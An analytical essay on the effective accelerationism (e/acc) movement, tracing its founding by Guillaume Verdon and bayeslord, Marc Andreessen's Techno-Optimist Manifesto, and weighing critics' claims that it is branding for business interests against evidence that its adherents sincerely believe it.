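# Effective accelerationism as marketing and as an ideology for business interests

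## What effective accelerationism says and who took it up

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is an online movement whose members want technology and markets to grow faster, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), and do not want governments to steer that growth. It began on Twitter (now X) in 2022 among a handful of pseudonymous users. By the end of 2023, several prominent technology investors and founders had taken up the label. By then, critics were describing the movement's cosmic philosophy as branding for people who stood to profit from light regulation, though its adherents reply that they believe what they write.

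The name "effective accelerationism" combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Accelerationism is a body of thought associated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats capitalism as a process with its own momentum that remakes society as it intensifies. The word "techno-capital" comes from Land and refers to technology and markets as one self-improving system.

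### The launch and the Notes

In a Twitter audio discussion in early 2023, the founders described how effective accelerationism started. A rough transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Two of them, who used the names Beff Jezos (a play on the founder of Amazon) and bayeslord, had been talking in online rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and another user, whom Jezos remembered as Zesty, came up with the name. bayeslord called it a joke label for beliefs that many people in technology already held. The group had no time to write long rebuttals, so it published bare principles, and bayeslord thought the brevity helped because it gave critics little to attack.

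A political worry was also behind the joke. bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation, and took the paper as an argument for world government and total surveillance. Effective altruists were gaining money and political influence at the time, and bayeslord feared that they would join the state in clamping down on new technology.

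Jezos publicly launched e/acc in May 2022 with a tweet that began "Introducing effective accelerationism". Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that many readers asked what e/acc was, and that Jezos later admitted the announcement was something of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation.

A more serious statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), followed on 10 July 2022. It sets out the doctrine as a list of short points that run from physics to politics. It starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of the origin of life. In this theory, matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at capturing free energy (energy that can do work) and dispersing it as heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that futures with more energy-capturing matter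 are exponentially more probable. In their account, living things copy themselves because more copies burn more energy, and intelligence is a faster version of the same process because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources.

They then turn to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms", meaning wholes made up of many agents. Under capitalism, they argue, these compete for resources, and money goes to the ones that are useful to civilisation at large. They conclude that capitalism is "a form of intelligence", and credit Land with the point.

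Jezos and bayeslord make two arguments against central control. The first rests on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies among its members. They apply this to firms, products and cultures, and conclude that a society which suppresses variety loses its ability to adapt. The second argument is that regulators know too little. They say regulators work from simple models of a chaotic system that they can observe only in part, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole hierarchy. They argue that even perfect surveillance would not help, because nobody could steer such a complicated system using a model simple enough for a human to understand. They therefore think it is best to let the free market find uses for a new technology. They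 present all this as a single chain of reasoning, though how far thermodynamics can support a conclusion about regulation is open to dispute.

Effective accelerationists believe the process tends towards a limit they call the technocapital singularity. They write of "having faith" in the process and of following the "will of the universe". In their view, humans have no guaranteed place in that future. They state that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

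If physics already favours growth, it is not obvious why anyone needs a movement to promote it. The founders answer with another term from Land's circle, hyperstition, which means a belief that helps to make itself true by changing how people act. On this view, pessimists about technology bring about stagnation and optimists bring about growth. This is why the movement is hostile to people who fear an AI catastrophe or want to slow development down, whom it derides as "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists).

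The founders' position on AI risk was less absolute than the slogans. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord calling reliability engineering "valuable work" and objecting to tweets that said e/acc opposed research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The movement rejected fear as the main guide to policy, and any arrangement that would leave a few companies and a government in control of AI.

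### Guillaume Verdon

Few people knew who Beff Jezos was until December 2023, when Forbes reporters identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and the founder of Extropic, a start-up that was developing AI hardware out of public view (Fortune, 2023). The reporters had matched recordings of his voice. Verdon confirmed the identification and complained that he had been cornered.

Verdon gave his own history soon afterwards in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He had trained in theoretical physics, taken a doctorate in quantum machine learning (the use of quantum computers to find patterns in data) and worked on quantum computing at Google before moving to X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company. He came to think thermodynamics was the physics most relevant to life on a human scale, and he wanted to build computers based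 on it. He left X, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors. Extropic aims to build chips for generative AI that exploit thermodynamic effects, so the company and the doctrine draw on the same branch of science. Verdon spoke of a "synergy" between his two identities and said he had written the e/acc manifesto around the time he founded the company.

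Verdon told Fridman that he started the anonymous account as a place to try out ideas he could not voice under his own name. Around the turn of 2022 he saw pessimism about technology spreading online and felt a duty to "engineer a movement of viral optimism about the future". He also wanted a "separation of AI and state", because he thought the worst outcome was a cartel of large AI companies protected by the government. When Fridman read him a list of proposed safety rules, Verdon called a fixed 30% of funding for safety arbitrary. He predicted that independent auditors would appear without being required, since customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, as a way to stop any one company from pulling far ahead.

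The doctrine has changed little since. In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon still tied progress to the second law of thermodynamics and called for a morality that does not depend on what a mind is made of. He proposed that the free energy a civilisation captures is a better measure of it than the pleasure or suffering it contains. He gave more weight than before to spreading AI capabilities widely, and said the greatest danger was a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest.

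### Marc Andreessen and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Asparouhova's list of early sympathisers includes Garry Tan, president of the start-up programme Y Combinator; Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom respectively; the science investor and former US official Jim O'Neill; and Marc Andreessen. Some put "e/acc" in their online names or profiles. Andreessen had the largest audience among them. He had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and in 2009 he started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz.

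A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. It earns a yearly management fee plus a share of the profits. Most young companies disappoint, so those profits depend on the few whose shares the firm can later sell for many times what it paid.

In the early 2023 discussion, Andreessen told the founders that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist" but perhaps not fully an effective one. He said that the main problem since the 1970s had been too little growth, and that when the economy stops growing, politics becomes a fight over how to divide it. Jezos told him he had "nailed it". Later in the diyhpl.us transcript, Andreessen summarised Land's picture of techno-capital as an intelligence that no one can stop and that has perhaps enslaved mankind. Amjad Masad, a software founder,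 replied that e/acc accepts techno-capital without the gloom, since capitalism "keeps giving". Andreessen agreed that "it's actually good".

Andreessen (2023) turned that view into a creed of some 5,000 words, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on a16z's website on 16 October 2023. Many of its sentences begin "We believe". Andreessen argues that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He considers markets the best way to organise technology because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, prices carry information that no central planner could collect. In his account, falling prices leave buyers with money to spend on other things, that spending leads to new products, and the "techno-capital machine" spirals upwards without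 end.

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Anyone who accepts this will see no conflict between an investor's profit and the public good, and will not suspect an investor's motives for promoting growth.

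Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold, and he thinks the world could hold 50 billion people or more. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". In a section headed "The Enemy", he lists ideas he blames for demoralising society, including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and the precautionary principle (roughly, that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe). He also attacks monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture there. Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them, usually to keep competitors out.

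Andreessen calls this a material philosophy, not a political one, and denies being a utopian. David Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. A notice at the foot of the manifesto's page attributes the views in a16z's posts to individual staff, not to the firm. The firm has nonetheless kept the manifesto in circulation by reissuing, on 1 January 2026, a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

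Many readers treated the manifesto as an e/acc document. Andreessen writes that he believes in accelerationism, calls the market a form of intelligence, credits Land with the techno-capital machine and names both @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord among his "patron saints". But he never uses the name e/acc, and he bases his case on economics and history, with hardly any physics. The two texts also differ on the standing of human beings. Andreessen calls people "the ultimate resource", says they will always be the masters of technology, and writes of the techno-capital machine, "It serves us." In the Notes, Jezos and bayeslord would accept a future in which intelligence has left the human form behind, a position that could appall an investor who agreed with the whole manifesto.

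The people involved do not form one group either. In a tweet reproduced in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan, with technological optimism at its core. Other optimists kept their distance. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) shared Andreessen's hopes but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. Buterin co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, so having a stake in the technology business does not by itself lead someone to the e/acc view.

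### Three claims inside the marketing charge

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White described both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as "a thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's "same old impulses", and as labels that let people brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. Many others have echoed this charge. Phrases like these can be read as any of three claims, and supporters and critics often argue past each other because they have different ones in mind.

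The **origin claim** is that e/acc was created to promote a business or a policy. It concerns what a few people intended in 2021 and 2022, so the relevant evidence is private messages, early drafts, the dates on which ideas first appeared, and any money that changed hands. The founders' public statements help only a little, since both a sincere founder and a calculating one would profess sincerity. Their intention to spread the ideas is also weak evidence. Jezos said in early 2023 that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", but people often design campaigns for causes they believe in. The founders were open about wanting to head off controls on AI, so the policy part of the claim is close to something they admit, while the business part is contested.

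The **adoption claim** is that investors and founders took up e/acc because it suited their interests. Verdon's intentions in 2022 are irrelevant to this claim. The relevant evidence is who joined and when, what they had believed before, and above all what they did when following the doctrine would have cost them money. Earlier beliefs are weaker evidence than they look. Andreessen published essays praising software and building long before e/acc existed, which suggests that he didn't adopt the outlook just because e/acc came along. But he was also a technology investor for much of that time, so his beliefs already matched his interests.

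The **effect claim** is that e/acc served business interests in practice, whatever anyone believed. Critics can test it by looking at laws, investments and appointments, without establishing anyone's motives. But technology companies lobbied against regulation before 2022 and would have continued without e/acc, and a bill that failed after e/acc supporters attacked it may have failed anyway. Critics therefore have to show that the movement had some effect on the result.

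Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose Verdon wrote the Notes purely out of fascination with thermodynamics, and investors then took them up because they disliked regulation. The origin claim would be false and the adoption claim true. If those investors' lobbyists would have won without any philosophy, the effect claim would be false too. Or suppose everyone involved was sincere, and their arguments still persuaded a legislature to drop a rule that would have cost AI companies money. Then only the effect claim would be true. Even if Verdon had planned the whole thing as publicity for Extropic, that wouldn't explain why Tan or Andreessen liked it.

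## The case that it is branding for business interests

Molly White wrote her essay in Citation Needed soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, and many commentators described the dispute as a fight between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. White thought the two camps had a great deal in common, because both assume that superhuman AI is close and both have a philosophy that can justify almost anything a follower already wants to do.

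White first makes this charge against effective altruism. Many effective altruists hold that a person does more good by taking a very well-paid job and donating the money than by working for a charity. White points out that the same reasoning excuses working for a weapons maker, or paying for cleaners and cars because the donor's time is so valuable. Her extreme case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist who went to prison after his company FTX collapsed. The e/acc argument is shorter. If faster technology is the highest good, building a company is already a good deed, and anyone who gets in the way is causing deaths.

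White also objects to the physics in the Notes. They mention a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", and she thinks such language "seems designed to woo" technologists, who tend to trust anything that sounds scientific. This is the closest she comes to claiming that effective accelerationism began as marketing, and her only evidence is the wording. A simpler explanation is Verdon's career in physics, which would probably have led him to thermodynamics even without a sales plan. White's remark is more convincing as an explanation of why the language appealed to readers, since few could check the theorem and many would have been impressed by it.

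White's best-known argument is a question: if effective altruism and effective accelerationism are serious moral philosophies, where are the billionaires who adopted one and decided that their fortunes were indefensible? She grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. She names no accelerationist who does, and offers Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu as the contrast. The question has force, since a moral doctrine should sometimes require its followers to give something up. But the pattern she describes has two possible explanations. Rich people may pick philosophies that flatter them, or people who already believe in building companies may get rich by building them. White also asks where the technologists' long manifestos on responsible development are, and Buterin's essay is close to one.

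White's case against Andreessen himself concerns his adoption of effective accelerationism, and it rests on timing. In 2023 technology workers were organising, a16z's bets on cryptocurrency had hurt its reputation, and legislators were holding hearings on AI. She reads the manifesto as expressing a wish to return to the years when people admired founders and regulators left them alone.

She also argues that debates over whether AI will cure every disease or kill everyone distract people from the badly paid human work behind AI systems, biased algorithms and the rights of artists, which suits companies that profit from AI. She gives no evidence about where public attention went. She also writes that both philosophies are better at justifying rich people's choices afterwards than at influencing important decisions. If so, e/acc changed little about what investors did, and any effect it had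 must have been on what other people allowed them to do.

### An old doctrine under a new name

Mattie Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Colquhoun belongs to an older, left-wing school of accelerationism. The bloggers who developed it around 2008 thought Land had described capitalism accurately, but they wanted to prove his conclusions wrong. The critic Mark Fisher, one of the central figures, explained that they wanted to speed up only the things capitalism sets going and then has to hold back, such as desires it can create but cannot satisfy, because those might lead beyond it. They did not want to speed up everything in capitalism and wait for it to collapse. Colquhoun complains that e/acc kept the name and the love of speed but dropped the aim of revolution, and that its supporters do not even try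 to distinguish progress from capitalist development.

This claim is about what the doctrine contains, and it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three claims. Colquhoun cites supporters' public statements, including Tan's description of himself as a moderate Democrat. Colquhoun finds the tweet funny but does not suggest that Tan was pretending. People can sincerely hold an old belief under a new name. But if the doctrine's political conclusions are much older than its thermodynamics, the physics probably did not lead most supporters to them.

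### What the label offers founders and investors

Ali Breland wrote in Mother Jones (2024) that putting "e/acc" in a display name signals to potential employers and investors that the user is slightly transgressive and shares their outlook. That would explain why ordinary technology workers, who have no venture fund to protect, adopted the label. Maxwell Foley, a contributor to a newsletter somewhere between e/acc and its opponents, told Breland that e/acc was a way for people in technology to network.

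Breland thinks the label also offers moral comfort. Jezos had posted that "giving money to charity is a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and had advised people to invest in start-ups instead. Effective altruism asks the rich to give their money away, whereas Jezos treats investing it as a gift in itself. Andreessen's claim that innovation is "inherently philanthropic" is similar. Breland adds that a16z and Tan's Y Combinator each had stakes in dozens of AI companies. These points support the adoption claim, but they are circumstantial, and the article quotes nobody who admits to taking up e/acc for money or a career.

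The journalist Max Read proposed a more specific commercial motive for Andreessen's manifesto, in an analysis that Observational Epidemiology's *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023) quotes at length. Read asks why a busy investor would put so much philosophy on his firm's website, and answers that "one obvious reason is marketing". Start-ups compete for money, but venture firms also compete for start-ups. Because a fund's profits depend on a few big successes, a firm gains a lot if the most promising founders prefer it to its rivals. Read expected the manifesto to appeal especially to young right-wing founders of defence and surveillance companies, whom Andreessen's firm, a16z, was courting through an investment programme called American Dynamism. He also noticed a contradiction between the manifesto's support for free markets and the firm's own activities. The programme's website celebrated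 the Apollo and Manhattan projects, both huge government undertakings, and the firm was backing companies that depend on government contracts.

Read's second explanation was that venture capital had lost credibility after a decade of embarrassing failures, while workers had gained bargaining power and economists were warming to industrial policy, in which the state directs investment. An investor in that position might turn to government contractors and also "grumble about all the people holding him back". The historian and essayist John Ganz (2023) endorsed this account and, in *Reading, Watching 10.29.23*, saw the manifesto as a symptom of trouble in one section of the capitalist class, whose members feared losing their social dominance. Turn and Work's *Oh, have we decided it's 1993 again?*, which recommends Dave Karpf's reply to the manifesto, also raised the crypto crash and higher interest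 rates as possible factors.

Read's two explanations differ on whether Andreessen meant what he wrote. He probably did if he was complaining about the crisis, but if he was marketing, he may only have been telling customers what they wanted to hear. If the crisis explanation were right, we would also expect fewer complaints once technology investing recovered. Yet a16z reissued its podcast episode on the manifesto in January 2026, when AI was attracting enormous sums. That slightly favours the marketing explanation, though reissuing an old recording takes almost no effort.

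E/acc's attacks on large AI companies are consistent with the charge that it serves business interests, if those interests belong to investors and smaller competitors. Andreessen argues that established companies design regulation to keep control of the AI market. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an interview with Torres, the podcast host Paris Marx responded that a venture capitalist has a material interest in saying so, because he makes his money from young companies that hope to grow at the expense of Google and Microsoft. E/acc's policies would also suit someone who simply disliked monopolies, as Verdon says he does.

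### Studies of AI executives and venture capital

Two academic papers from 2025 examine this kind of writing more systematically. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) studies how powerful people in AI write about technology. Pérez-Urbina defines the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" as an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems, and he treats e/acc as a version that makes acceleration a moral duty. He first listed 19 leading figures: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the largest generative AI companies and of the chip maker Nvidia, partners at venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. From 32 texts, he then chose 14 published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written the most.

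Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences, for example as treating technology as the engine of progress or as admitting a risk. He counted the labels per thousand words, gave the more central ideas double weight, and added up a score for the doctrine and a score against it. The first score minus the second shows which way a text leans. The smaller score divided by the sum of both shows how balanced the text is, from 0 (entirely one-sided) to 0.5. A text that scores 10 for and 5 against leans towards the doctrine by 5 and has a balance of one third.

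The typical text was moderately favourable to the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two pieces, the manifesto and *Why AI Will Save the World*, were extreme examples of one-sided praise. Remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on his company's safety policy were at the other end of the range. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main driver of progress. The writers often acknowledged risks, but frequently just before proposing more technology as the answer. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the texts became more polarised and, overall, more favourable to the doctrine.

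The differences among the seven writers' views are a problem for a simple version of the marketing charge. All seven had a large stake in AI, so a financial interest alone is not enough to make someone write like Andreessen. A critic could reply, following Marx, that their interests differ, since safety rules may cost an established AI company less than they cost the newcomers a venture firm backs.

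The scores also call for some caution. Pérez-Urbina's scheme counts any rebuttal of a worry about AI as support for the doctrine, however good the rebuttal is, and a manifesto will always look one-sided beside remarks on a safety policy. He left out e/acc's founders, as well as tweets and most spoken material, where e/acc ideas mainly appear. He also warns that the scores do not objectively measure what anyone believes.

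*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is a theoretical paper about why investors stay excited about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It draws on statements and documents from AGI's promoters, but has no sampling procedure or scores like Pérez-Urbina's. In this account, ordinary hype rises quickly and ends in disappointment when the product arrives, while "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check the promise now and the money can keep coming. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will be worth gives promoters room to tell attractive stories. These stories bring in investment, which makes the goal look more credible.

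Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital is suited to this because it speculates in four ways. Venture capitalists imagine future industries, put money into companies without profits, and bet on technologies that do not exist yet. They also speculate ethically, by backing projects that are supposed to safeguard humanity, which lets them present a gamble as a duty. The paper cites Andreessen's manifesto as an example of the accompanying politics, which combines faith in free markets with a view of democratic government as an obstacle. The e/acc founders' technocapital singularity, which has no date, fits this pattern of speculation.

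Belsunces Gonçalves gives examples of how grand stories attract investment but does not measure the effect, so the paper cannot show how much investment came from those stories and how much from products that worked. The paper also groups longtermists, who give moral priority to the far future, with free-market libertarians as opponents of regulation. But many longtermists want governments to intervene in AI, which is e/acc's main objection to them.

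### From "it suits them" to "they do not believe it"

Critics often show that e/acc is convenient and then imply that nobody believes it. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* says Andreessen wrote his earlier essays, *Why Software Is Eating the World* and *It's Time to Build*, "to support his investments". According to the article, readers should infer his motive from who he is and where he published. He does stand to gain if markets alone decide which technologies people get, and he published the first essay in 2011, when his firm, a16z, was two years old. But an investor who sincerely thought software would transform the economy would have made the same investments and written the same essay. The article also quotes Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, who says the ideology is about 200 years old, and some people have presumably believed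 it in that time.

Breland calls e/acc a phrase "passing itself off as an ideology" and observes that its adherents never settle what will happen to human beings. He writes that it is "almost as if" they cared less about coherent ideas or humanity's fate than about a moral excuse for getting rich. But inconsistent beliefs don't show that adherents are insincere, since many people sincerely hold beliefs that conflict. By the end of the article, he describes e/acc as "a form of denial and bargaining" by an industry that has lost the public's admiration, which implies that its adherents believe what they say.

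Some critics cite supporters' use of Nick Land as evidence of bad faith. Breland writes that the founders avoided admitting Land's influence, probably because of his reputation as a racist, and Foley accuses the movement of burying the part of Land's philosophy in which everyone dies. But the Notes credit Land by name and openly say that intelligence need not stay biological. The accusation fits Andreessen better. Read points out that the manifesto gets Land backwards, since Land thinks techno-capital uses people and will discard them, while Andreessen says it works for us. Read asks whether Andreessen had read Land at all. But Andreessen had accurately summarised Land's bleak version in the Twitter discussion earlier that year, so he knew what he was changing. He may have wanted a version of Land that was easier to sell, or he may simply have disagreed with him.

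Diehl, in *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, says that industry leaders who talk about AGI "are not sincere". Kayfabe is the professional wrestling term for presenting a staged fight as real. Diehl is writing about AGI, not e/acc, and presents the leaders' insincerity as something most people already know. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* argues that dismissing founders and executives as "mere showmen" is a misreading, because their opinions often come from distinct philosophical traditions. But opinions that come from a philosophical tradition can still be insincere. To show that a supporter does not believe in e/acc, a critic would need something like a private message that contradicts the supporter's public statements, or conduct that makes no sense if the belief is real. None of these critics produces such a message. Read's point about government contracts comes closest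 to showing such conduct, but it is weak evidence because a person can want less regulation and still sell to the state.

### Critics who think the beliefs are real

Other critics worry that these people mean what they say. The philosopher Émile Torres once belonged to the transhumanist movement, which aims to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think drive the race to build AGI. Transhumanism is the first of the seven, and effective altruism and longtermism are the last two.

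Torres treats e/acc as a variant of the same creed in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet across, e/acc and effective altruism would lie an inch apart, with the researchers who study AI's present harms about three feet away. The two camps disagree about how dangerous AGI is, whether governments should regulate it, and what to maximise, which is energy use for e/acc and something like happiness for longtermists. But both want an enormous civilisation spread across the stars, and neither insists that its inhabitants be biological. Torres also traces the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, to the Extropians, a group of libertarian transhumanists active in the 1990s. These connections suggest that the founders drew on ideas enthusiasts had discussed for decades, which makes it less likely that they invented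 e/acc to sell chips.

Torres (2025) told the journalist Doug Henwood, in an interview that ZNetwork reprinted, that Silicon Valley's leaders "truly believe that this is the right thing to be doing". Torres says this belief is why they feel entitled to build a world for post-humans without asking anyone else. Torres notes that Andreessen once put "TESCREALIST" in his Twitter profile, but this is thin evidence because he may have been joking when he adopted his critics' insult.

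Torres does not rule out self-interest. In the conversation with Marx, Torres suggested that Musk already wanted to colonise space and then found in longtermism a "superficially plausible" moral justification for doing so. This is a claim about why Musk adopted longtermism, and it could be true even if he sincerely believes in it.

Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that if technology follows a fixed path, democratic debate about it is pointless and the people already in charge keep their power. He calls the result a form of fascism. His argument fits the movement's slogans better than its founders' theory, because their idea of hyperstition assumes that the future depends partly on what people believe.

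In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), who writes on technology policy, criticizes a wider "cult of AI", in which e/acc would be only one strand. She says that until 2025 she thought such ideas too strange to be worth arguing with, but she changed her mind because people who hold them had gained power. Her example is SpaceX's public share sale in June 2026, when the company's pitch relied heavily on the claim that AGI was near. Maréchal agrees that this was hype but says the hype rests on real beliefs. She fears that policymakers who hear only a sales pitch will ignore those beliefs until it is too late.

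Other writers doubt that so many people share one creed. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL idea "highly polemical" and says it ignores much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many people who worry about AI safety expect it to either kill everyone or make them immortal. If Brennan is right, Torres's argument fits Verdon, who writes about the will of the universe, much better than it fits Andreessen, whose view of AI would require confidence in technology and markets but no cosmic faith.

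## The case that its adherents believe it

Sincere belief seems to explain the movement's beginnings in 2022 more simply than a plan to promote a chip company or talk legislators out of regulating AI. Verdon left a secure job before the movement had much of a following, and he wrote under a joke name that hid both his doctorate and his company. He told readers that intelligence would have to leave the human body behind, an idea unlikely to appeal to customers or senators. Many of his early followers were anonymous engineers at large companies they had come to dislike. However, each piece of this evidence is weaker than it first looks.

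### What Verdon gave up

Verdon told Hsu that he was well established in quantum computing when he left the field, and he described leaving as an application of e/acc. He said the movement advises young people to find the action that would do most to raise civilisation on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. For him that meant building energy-efficient AI hardware. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that he also left in disgust, complaining that big technology companies select people who want status over people who want to build. She adds that he took out a personal loan, as well as selling his car and moving in with his parents.

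Verdon made real sacrifices, but he made them all for Extropic. Plenty of founders quit good jobs and live cheaply without any theory of the universe, because owning a large share of a successful company can make them very rich. Extropic has since received about $14 million in seed funding (its first substantial money from investors), according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The sacrifices are good evidence that Verdon believed in thermodynamic computing, which he says many people dismissed outright, but much weaker evidence that he believed in e/acc.

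The order of events weakens them further. Verdon told Hsu that he wrote the Notes in what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before the company took over his life, so he had already chosen the company. The philosophy may have guided that choice before he wrote it down, since he had been discussing such ideas online for some time, but the main evidence for this is his own later recollection.

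A sacrifice that Verdon made for e/acc without helping Extropic would be stronger evidence that he believes in it. The most likely example is his time. He complained to Hsu that arguing with people is a lot of work when he could be building chips. But he also said that shared beliefs steer talent and money, and therefore determine which technologies people build. If he is right, the time he spends arguing may also help Extropic.

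### The pseudonym

Fortune noted that few readers could have connected Beff Jezos with Extropic before the Forbes article, so the account was a poor advertisement for the company. Anonymity also kept Verdon from using his credentials. He told Hsu that his prestigious job would have biased readers in his favour, and that he wanted to see how people would receive his ideas without it. He also had a more practical reason to hide his identity. He felt watched at Google, and he picked a name that would lead anyone curious about the account towards Amazon.

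The pseudonym is the best evidence against the business version of the origin claim, but it is not conclusive. Extropic was also a secret, so it had no public product to advertise. It did need investors and engineers, and Verdon could have told them privately that he was Jezos. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that reporters contacted his investors before the Forbes article appeared, and that the investors then warned him it was coming. He did not say whether they already knew about Jezos. If early investors or employees said the account had drawn them to the company, the pseudonym would be much weaker evidence.

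Anonymity can also help someone with a financial interest. While Jezos was accusing large AI companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors, most of his readers could not have known that he was building AI hardware with investors' money. He would have faced questions about that under his own name. Verdon told Fridman that pseudonyms protect people who criticise the powerful, and that executives at AI companies now knew where to put pressure on him. That may be his real reason, but the pseudonym still kept relevant information from readers.

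Since the unmasking, the persona and the company have appeared together. Reason introduced Verdon through both, and Deep Tech Week's event page is titled *Beff Jezos* and describes Extropic's chips and funding in his biography. The name is clearly useful to the company now, but that does not mean Verdon planned it, because he could have revealed the connection at any time and did so only when reporters were about to.

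### Tenets that a marketer would leave out

A publicist would surely have cut the passages about the human form from the Notes, but Verdon has kept defending them, even in the 2026 conversation with Hsu, which they recorded for a documentary aimed at a general audience. He expected some future minds to be purely artificial, with no tie to humanity, and said he was at peace with that. He suggested that people should adapt their culture to help machines persist, as well as adapt machines to human wishes. He said that when rationalists accuse him of maximising suffering, he asks them what suffering is, since physics does not define it. Few advertising campaigns would require peer-reviewed papers, but he said he was working on some with researchers from the school of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to set out the framework.

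A desire for attention explains the slogans better than it explains the Notes, where the post-human passages come after a long series of points about thermodynamics and control theory. It also doesn't explain why Verdon repeats the same views in long, good-humoured interviews. There is still some reason to doubt his sincerity, since shocking statements attract attention and Verdon himself called Jezos an "instrumental character".

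A more serious objection is that the post-human tenet suits a hardware company. In the Notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that working directly on the technology for moving intelligence out of biology is one of the best ways to speed up civilisation's growth. In its funding announcement, quoted in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Extropic says it is building "the ultimate substrate for generative AI in the physical world". An engineer who accepted the Notes would have had a moral reason to apply for a job there. The tenet might therefore attract the few people Extropic most needed, even if it repelled the public.

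E/acc's lack of any particular attachment to human bodies would not help a lobbyist, because it would not reassure a legislator who is wondering whether to regulate AI. This tenet therefore counts against the idea that Verdon designed e/acc as a respectable front for deregulation. Andreessen promises in his manifesto that people will remain the masters of technology, which is much closer to what a front would look like.

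### Followers with less to gain

Verdon and Andreessen both own stakes in technology companies, so ordinary supporters may offer better evidence of sincere belief. Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that many participants in the early late-night discussions worked for large technology companies, found their employers unambitious, and used pseudonyms because they feared trouble at work. Jezos said that such engineers had learned to hate themselves because everyone told them they were doing harm, and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. Asparouhova also notes that the label spread among technologists who did not work on AI.

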